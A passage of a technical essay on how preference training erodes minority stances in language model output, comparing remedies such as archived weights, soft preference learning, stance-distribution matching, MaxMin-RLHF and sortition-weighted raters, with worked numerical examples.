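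Stored weights are a more exact archive than either, because they preserve an old model's probability for every possible reply, including stances that its successors no longer express. Anthropic announced in November 2025 that it would preserve the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. That commitment does not necessarily cover intermediate checkpoints, which could be the last ones to contain a stance that preference training removed.

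Archiving an old model does not change the current one, which still recommends the care home, and outsiders cannot query an archived model that the company no longer offers. To recover answer B, developers would have to sample from the archived model, select replies that recommend B and add them to the next round's data. Sampling is the easy part, since collecting 200 such replies takes about 2,000 samples if the old model gives B 10% of the time, and about 20,000 if it gives B 1% of the time. The same raters as before then judge these replies, so the migration-selection balance applies to them as much as to human-written examples.

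An old model can also restore only behaviours it once had. For example, storing the 21 surveyed models that seldom expressed traditional values would preserve that gap. Human-written answers and individual raters' votes are therefore worth storing too, preferably with anonymous rater identifiers. Developers could then train a new reward model that weights the raters differently, which they cannot do from combined scores alone.

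The original data must also stay separate from later output. In one of Gilestro's simulations, a population that used its own collapsed output as its new reference never recovered the items it had lost.

The original reference model is a kind of archive that stays in use during training if developers keep it for the KL penalty. At β = 1, it protects B better (6.9%) than a quarter of real data does with a moving reference (5.1%), but at β = 0.1, B still becomes very rare.

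## Remedies that change the training objective, and the choice of what to protect

Real data and archived replies bring a rare stance back into the training set, but preference training then selects against it as before. Developers can instead change what preference training rewards, so that a minority stance keeps a share of the output even though most raters vote against it. They first have to decide which stances to protect, because many rare behaviours are faults.

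### Purging

Inbreeding has the useful side effect of exposing harmful recessive alleles to selection, which can then remove them, a process geneticists call purging. A harmful recessive allele with a frequency of 1% affects about 1 in 10,000 animals when they mate at random, but about 26 in 10,000 offspring of full siblings, because siblings often carry copies of the same allele. A conservation programme that protected every rare allele would also keep the harmful ones.

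Training also removes rare faults, such as the language mixing and formatting mistakes in GLM-4.5, and an objective that rewarded rarity for its own sake would protect them. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, which proposes such an objective, warns that more diversity can preserve undesirable or low-quality outputs if the reward does not penalise them enough.

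Frequency alone can't show which rare replies are worth protecting. Suppose a user asks how to care for their father, and most replies recommend a care home. Another 1% suggest doubling his sleeping pills so that he needs less supervision, and 1% suggest a shared house run by friends. Every measure of variety treats these two rare replies alike, and most raters would prefer the care home to either. Developers have to judge the content to tell them apart, for example by asking whether informed people who hold the view would stand by the reply. If developers don't make that judgement, the training objective still determines which rare replies survive.

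### For and against a narrow default

A model that always recommends the care home unless told otherwise has some advantages. Dierking and colleagues accept that a narrow default can be a useful fallback when a model lacks context, if users can override it. Their example is an assistant that suggests recipes with animal products until it learns that the user is vegan. A narrow default is consistent, so a daughter who asks the same question twice does not get opposite advice. It can also be more accurate. Slocum and colleagues found that standard DPO did best on easy and medium mathematics problems, where a model gains little from trying several approaches.

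One objection to this approach is that it depends on users being able to override the default. In Dierking and colleagues' own experiments, one-sided training weakened the model's ability to take the other side, so the default could become the only option. Many users also never state a perspective, because they don't know that the answer depends on one. Finally, some tasks require knowing how many people hold each preference. Xiao and colleagues imagine a restaurant chain that must choose between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish, and needs to know whether its customers split 90 to 10 or 20 to 80.

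Training in rounds is another reason for caution. If a model recommends that the father move in with his daughter (answer B) only when a user asks for other perspectives, that answer will be missing from the ordinary replies that train the next model. To preserve it, a developer who wants a narrow default would have to include such requests in every round's data. That may be enough for advice, where a user can ask again, but it does not help someone simulating a survey.

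### Who sets the target

Protecting B also requires deciding how much of it to keep. In the running example, 10% of people would give B as their own answer, but 40% of raters prefer it to the care home when shown both. A model that matches people's own answers would write B 10% of the time, and one that matches the raters' votes would write it 40%. Giving the two answers equal shares would put B at 50%, and giving all eleven stances equal shares would put it at 9%. Each method below either builds in one of these targets or requires the developer to set one.

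Dierking and colleagues separate the question of which principles should govern a model, and who should select them, from the technical problem of making the model follow them. Their method leaves the first question to the developer. A representative panel could answer it instead, but someone must still choose the population the panel represents. A target also makes sense only where reasonable people disagree. If 10% of the public is wrong about a drug dose, a model should not repeat the error in 10% of its replies.

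We can compare the methods by asking whether they protect the rarest variant or only the average, whether developers must know the groups of raters beforehand, how much they reduce quality, and whether the protection lasts through a second round of training.

### Matching the votes

Under the standard objective, no single β makes a model match its raters on every question. Xiao and colleagues looked for a penalty that would, derived a differential equation that it must satisfy, and solved it. Their method, preference-matching RLHF, maximises

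average of [r(x, y) − log π(y)]

The average of −log π(y) is the Shannon entropy, so the objective rewards variety directly. The best model gives each reply the probability

π(y) = exp(r(y)) / (sum of exp(r) over all replies)

The reference model has dropped out. With a 60–40 vote between two answers, B gets 40% whether it started at 10% or at 1%.

This pure version fails for language, because "all replies" includes every possible string of tokens. Nonsensical strings may each score badly, but there are so many that together they can take most of the probability. Xiao and colleagues therefore apply the entropy bonus only to replies that the reference model gives at least a threshold probability, and keep the KL penalty for the rest.

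The threshold can exclude the variants that need the bonus. If each answer is a single reply, and the reference model gives 90% to the care home and 10% to B, then B gets its 40% with a threshold of 5%. With a threshold of 30%, only the care home qualifies for the bonus, and B gets 6.3%, slightly less than the 6.9% it would get from standard training at β = 1.

Xiao and colleagues measured how far a model's relative probabilities for two replies diverged from the reward model's predicted votes, with zero meaning a perfect match. For Llama-2-7B at β = 1, the divergence fell from 2.23 with standard RLHF to 1.57 with their method, and for the smaller OPT-1.3B it fell from 1.16 to 0.68. The Llama model's replies also became much longer (254 tokens on average, up from 108), and its perplexity rose from 4.82 to 5.64, which Xiao and colleagues treat as a sign of worse language. The measured entropy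 of its output fell from 1.05 to 0.79, although the objective rewards entropy. The model therefore matched the reward model's preferences more closely, but these figures do not show that its replies became more varied.

Slocum and colleagues keep the reference model but separate two effects of the KL penalty. The penalty rewards entropy and, at the same time, punishes replies that the reference model finds improbable. Their method, soft preference learning, gives each effect its own price:

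average reward + α · (entropy of π) − β · (average of −log π_ref over the model's replies)

If a share p of raters prefers a reply to its only alternative, the best model is proportional to

π_ref(y)^(β/α) · p^(1/α)

Setting α equal to β gives standard RLHF. A larger α brings the result closer to the votes and weakens the influence of the reference model. The table shows B's share for a 60–40 vote and β = 0.1.

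| Entropy price α | B starts at 10% | B starts at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (standard) | 0.19% | 0.02% |
| 0.2 | 4.2% | 1.3% |
| 1 | 35% | 30% |

Raising the sampling temperature of a finished model also makes rare answers more common, but it flattens the odds at every token, so unlikely words accumulate and long replies become nonsense. Soft preference learning instead flattens the odds between whole replies and keeps their order the same. Slocum and colleagues tested it on a Mistral model, using three measures of quality and three of diversity. It gave a better trade-off than ordinary temperature for all nine pairs of measures. On the hardest school mathematics problems, with 128 attempts each, it beat standard DPO by 10%.

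Quality still declined at high diversity, and the best settings lay between standard training and α = 1. This limits how much the method can protect a minority, since most of the protection in the table comes from the largest α. The method also cannot distinguish a minority with stable preferences from careless raters, so a large α preserves rating errors too.

### Matching a chosen distribution

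Stance-distribution matching, the method that Dierking and colleagues propose, does not take its target from the votes. The developer specifies how often each stance should appear, and training maximises

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) − γ · KL(stance shares ‖ target shares)

where γ is the price of missing the target. At the optimum, a stance's share is proportional to

(share under standard RLHF)^(β/(β + γ)) × (target share)^(γ/(β + γ))

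Within each stance, the replies keep the relative probabilities that standard training would give them, so the objective changes how often B appears but not which versions of B the model is most likely to write.

Suppose the target for B is 10%, γ is 1 and the vote is again 60 to 40. At β = 0.1, B gets 7.1% instead of 0.19%. At β = 0.01, where standard training would practically eliminate it, B still gets 6.9%. Dierking and colleagues prove that, with γ fixed, every stance with a positive target keeps a share above zero however strong the reward pressure becomes. But that share can be very small. If the best care-home reply scored ten points higher than the best reply of type B, B would end up with about five replies in a million.

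The proof covers the ideal objective, but the version used in training differs from it. In each update, the model writes eight replies to each of eight prompts. One language model judges which prompts are relevant to the value in question, and another rates the replies on a seven-point scale. A reply gets a bonus if its stance has recently been rarer than the target and a penalty if it has been more common. The method pools the recent shares over all relevant prompts, because estimating them for each prompt separately would take many more samples. A model could therefore meet a balanced target by always recommending the care home for the father and always recommending family care for a sick aunt.

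Dierking and colleagues tested the method in two runs with a Llama model. Each run rewarded one side of one cultural value and set a target for a different value. In the first, the rewarded side's share of default answers rose from 43% to 97%, while divergence from the target on attitudes to hierarchy fell from 0.58 to 0.24. In the second, divergence from the target on individualism fell from 1.12 to 0.67, mainly because neutral answers fell from 24% to 14%. The target gave neutral answers no weight, so their decline counts as an improvement, though a user who wanted a balanced summary might disagree.

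In the situation of answer B, the reward and the target apply to the same value, and neither run tested this. The second run comes closest, because many of its questions involved both the rewarded value and the targeted one, and its improvement was smaller. The rewarded values had no target and became as one-sided as under standard training, so the method protects only the disagreements that someone has listed.

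Plain supervised fine-tuning also learns proportions from data. Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four small models on people's answers to three large surveys. Three of the models started with median collision probabilities (the chance that two answers match) 1.6 to 2.9 times the human level, and with enough data all four came close to that level. On programming tasks, some models started with too much variety, and fine-tuning reduced it. A developer who has thousands of representative answers may therefore not need a new objective at this stage. But collision probability is one minus heterozygosity and responds mainly to common answers, so a close match is weak evidence that the model preserves a stance found in 1% of answers. Standard preference training afterwards could also undo the match.

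### Rewarding rarity

In some species, some alleles are advantageous because they are rare. Many plants reject pollen that carries one of their own self-incompatibility alleles, so pollen with an uncommon allele can fertilise more plants. As the allele spreads, its advantage shrinks. Geneticists call this negative frequency-dependent selection, and it can maintain dozens of alleles at once.

Inverse probability scaling works in a similar way. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* traces collapse to the fact that a common answer receives more updates simply because the model writes it more often. The proposed correction divides each answer's reward by its current frequency:

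scaled reward = r(answer) / p(answer)

Each answer's share settles in proportion to its reward. With rewards of 0.6 for the care home and 0.4 for B, the model would end up at 60% and 40%, regardless of the starting shares.

In practice, the frequency is estimated from a small group of replies to the same prompt. If B appears once in a group of 16, its reward is multiplied by up to 16, but if it doesn't appear, there is no reward to increase. A stance found in 10% of replies is absent from a group of 16 about 19% of the time, and a stance found in 1% is usually absent. The researchers also set a minimum frequency in the formula, because very large multipliers make training unstable. With a minimum of 0.2, no reward is multiplied by more than 5.

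The test results are striking where the correct answers form a finite list. The researchers counted how many of the valid solutions to a puzzle a trained language model found:

| Task | Standard method | Inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs that fit the data | 16% | 44% |
| Three-dimensional shapes that fit a projection | 32% | 90% |
| Logical rules that fit the observations | 10% | 61% |

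On the first task, the result depended heavily on the settings. With groups of four, the method found 18% of the solutions, hardly more than the standard method did.

Two problems make it harder to use for contested questions. First, the shares depend on where the reward scale has its zero, and the scores of a Bradley-Terry reward model have no natural zero. Adding one point to both rewards in the example would move B from 40% to 47%. Second, poor answers also get a share in proportion to their reward. If one good answer had a reward of 1 and ten kinds of faulty answer had 0.1 each, half of the output would be faulty.

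GX-Chen and colleagues avoid the second problem by deciding first which replies are good. Their method, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), takes a good reply that the reference model writes often and raises the rewards of good but rarer replies until all have the same probability at the optimum. By the odds formula, the two answers come out equal if

r(B) = r(A) + β · log[π_ref(A)/π_ref(B)]

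For B at 10% and β = 0.1, this means a score 0.22 points higher than the care home's. For a stance at 1%, the gap would be 0.46 points, so even a very rare stance needs only a moderate bonus.

GX-Chen and colleagues report more diversity with no loss of quality, both in language models and in a model that designs molecules. Whether their method protects answer B depends on the standard for a good reply. B gets as much probability as the care home answer if it meets that standard, even if only 1% of people want B, but it gets no protection if it falls just short. The method also gives equal treatment to individual replies rather than to stances, so a stance that the model can express in many good ways would get more of the total probability than one it can express in only a few.

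### Protecting groups

The methods so far do not ask who prefers which answer. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, begin with the raters. They prove that a single reward model cannot represent sufficiently diverse preferences, and instead learn several, using an algorithm that alternates between sorting raters into groups and fitting a reward model to each group. Training then maximises the result for whichever group does worst:

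maximise the smallest value, over all groups u, of [average r_u − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)]

A group's size does not appear in this formula, so a tenth of the raters can count as much as the other nine tenths. In the earlier example, 90% of people value the care home at 1 and the daughter's house at 0.5, while the other 10% value them at 0 and 1. Without the KL penalty, the best solution recommends the daughter's house two thirds of the time, which gives both groups a value of 0.67. Compared with always recommending the care home, this raises the minority's value from 0 to 0.67 and lowers the average over all users from 0.9 to 0.67.

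The algorithm strongly protects any group it finds. If careless or malicious raters formed their own group and scored every sensible reply low, training would concentrate on pleasing them. Comparing scores between groups is also questionable, because votes show only differences within a group, not whether one group is worse off than another.

A further problem is that the objective gives a small group a large influence even though its reward model is trained on few votes and captures little of what the group wants. *SharedRep-RLHF* repeats a small experiment from the original work, in which most raters liked positive film reviews and a minority liked concise ones. The smaller the minority, the worse the trained model served it. MaxMin-RLHF needed a minority share of roughly 20% before the two groups approached parity. This is one experiment with a small model, and a larger dataset would lower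 the threshold, because accuracy depends on the number of minority votes as well as their share.

SharedRep-RLHF addresses this by learning the features of replies from everyone's votes, and only the weights on those features from each group's own votes. The table shows the minority's average score on two tasks. With a perfect reward model, that score would be 0.81 for film reviews and 0.42 for mathematics.

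| Minority share | Reviews: MaxMin | Reviews: SharedRep | Mathematics: MaxMin | Mathematics: SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Sharing features helped most when the minority was small, and in mathematics it became a disadvantage once the minority reached 15%. The tasks suit the method because both groups shared some preferences, such as for concise reviews or correct solutions. People who favour the care home and people who favour the daughter's house may both like clear prose, but that would teach a reward model little about family duty. The experiments also assume that developers know which group each rater belongs to.

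*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* drops that assumption. Its method, preference-aware RLHF, sorts raters into clusters by the replies they preferred and trains a separate reward model for each cluster. Accuracy in predicting votes rose from 46.9% to 67.9%, and the gap between the best- and worst-served groups shrank from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points.

This is weaker evidence of a benefit to minorities than it seems. Random guessing would correctly predict 50% of pairwise votes, so the pooled model was easy to beat. The three groups of simulated raters were the same size, so none was a numerical minority, although the results label two of them as minorities. The researchers also did not train a language model on the new rewards. Someone would still have to combine the separate reward models or decide which one applies to a given user.

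Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, train one model that sees a description of the user, and they compare each reply's score only with past scores from that user's group. Suppose replies typically score 0.8 for one group and 0.3 for another. A reply that scores 0.4 for a member of the second group is better than usual for that group, but would look poor against an average across both. In a test of predicting which of four films a user would watch next, accuracy rose from 63.8% to 65.8%. The approach supports steerability more than default variety, since the model adapts to the user described to it, and it needs group labels or clusters during training.

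*MPO* (2025) notes that MaxMin-RLHF is unstable to train because it has to balance competing objectives, and that its additional reward models and reinforcement learning require a lot of computation.

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes that a model should reflect each group in proportion to its size, which would give small groups a fairer share without making all shares equal. It notes that if slightly more than half of the raters prefer one of two answers, both RLHF and Nash learning can produce only that answer, and a tiny shift in opinion would then reverse the result. This applies to training without an effective KL penalty, because such a penalty softens the result of a near-tie. Proportionality would also avoid the overshoot of MaxMin-RLHF, in which a tenth of the users determined two thirds of the answers. However, it requires an estimate of each group's size, which pooled pairwise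 votes cannot always provide.

### Changing who is counted

Developers can also leave the objective unchanged and correct the pool of raters. *Pluralistic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* uses sortition, the lottery that selects members of a citizens' assembly, in two ways. Hard Panel trains only on the votes of a single panel that meets demographic quotas. Soft Panel keeps all the votes but weights each rater by the chance that the lottery would select them.

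The researchers trained Llama models with DPO on PRISM data and compared them using 75 principles from a representative American panel. Hard Panel performed best, and Soft Panel also did better than training on the full dataset. Soft Panel was more competitive on a second dataset, because strict selection discarded much of the better data.

A representative pool of raters removes one cause of loss, but training still favours the majority. Suppose 10% of the population prefers B to the care home, but only 2% of the raters do. If B's share starts at 10%, training at β = 1 would reduce it to 0.2% with the original pool and 1.2% with a corrected one. At β = 0.1, B would practically vanish in either case. A small panel can also miss a rare view, and demographic quotas do not help if that view is spread evenly over all groups.

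### The methods compared

The table gives the answers to the four questions for each method that has test results. "In theory" refers to a second round that reaches its optimum and uses the same votes, with the first round's model as the new reference.

| Method | What it protects | What developers must know | Cost in quality | Second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference-matching RLHF | Replies above a probability threshold | Nothing about groups | Longer replies, higher perplexity | Untested; stable in theory above the threshold |
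| Soft preference learning | All answers, roughly by votes if α is large | Nothing about groups | Quality falls at high diversity | Untested; settles above zero in theory |
| Stance-distribution matching | Every stance with a positive target | The stances and their target shares | Little evidence beyond the reward | Untested; stable in theory |
| Inverse probability scaling | Answers that appear in the sampled group | Which replies count as the same answer | None on tasks with checkable answers | Untested; stable in theory |
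| MARA | Every reply that counts as good | A standard for good replies | None reported | Untested; stable in theory |
| MaxMin-RLHF | The worst-off group, less reliably if it is small | Groups, which it can infer | Unstable and expensive training | Untested |
| SharedRep-RLHF | The worst-off group, including small ones | Each rater's group | Worse than MaxMin for larger minorities in mathematics | Untested |
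| Preference-aware RLHF | Each group's average | Groups, which it infers | Unknown, as no language model was trained | Untested |
| Personalised GRPO (Wang and colleagues) | Each group's average | Group labels or clusters | No loss of general reasoning found | Untested |
| Sortition weighting | The average of a representative pool | Raters' demographics | Hard Panel may discard good data | Untested; losses continue in theory |

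Stance-distribution matching most directly protects a stance that developers can name. Soft preference learning requires less knowledge and is better tested, but it protects a minority well only at settings that reduce quality. For a small group of raters, SharedRep-RLHF has the best results, as long as the group shares some preferences with the other raters. None of these methods protects a stance that the model no longer produces, that no rater supports and that nobody has listed.

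### Through a second round

The formulas allow a prediction about repeated rounds, even though experiments do not yet. Under soft preference learning with a moving reference, the log-odds of B move towards

ln(40/60) / (α − β)

With α = 0.2 and β = 0.1, B's share falls to 4.2% in the first round and levels off at 1.7%. In standard training, α equals β, so the formula has no finite value and B's share never levels off. Stance-distribution matching does better in theory. With γ = 1 and a target of 10%, B's share settles at 6.9% for any β, because the target stays fixed while the reference model changes.

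These predictions assume that nothing else in the pipeline selects against B. Suppose preference matching has worked perfectly and the model writes B 40% of the time. The developers then build the next round's SFT data by rejection sampling, with ten candidates per prompt and a reward model that always scores the care home higher. B would be selected only when all ten candidates were B, which happens about once in 9,500 prompts, so this ordinary filtering step would remove nearly all the B responses that the new objective had preserved.

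Developers would therefore have to apply the target when selecting training data as well, for example by choosing the best reply within each stance and then mixing the stances in the intended proportions. The six-round experiment proposed earlier could test this with little extra work. One version would use only a protective objective, and another would also select the SFT data stance by stance. If B remained only in the second version, the objective alone would not be enough to preserve it.
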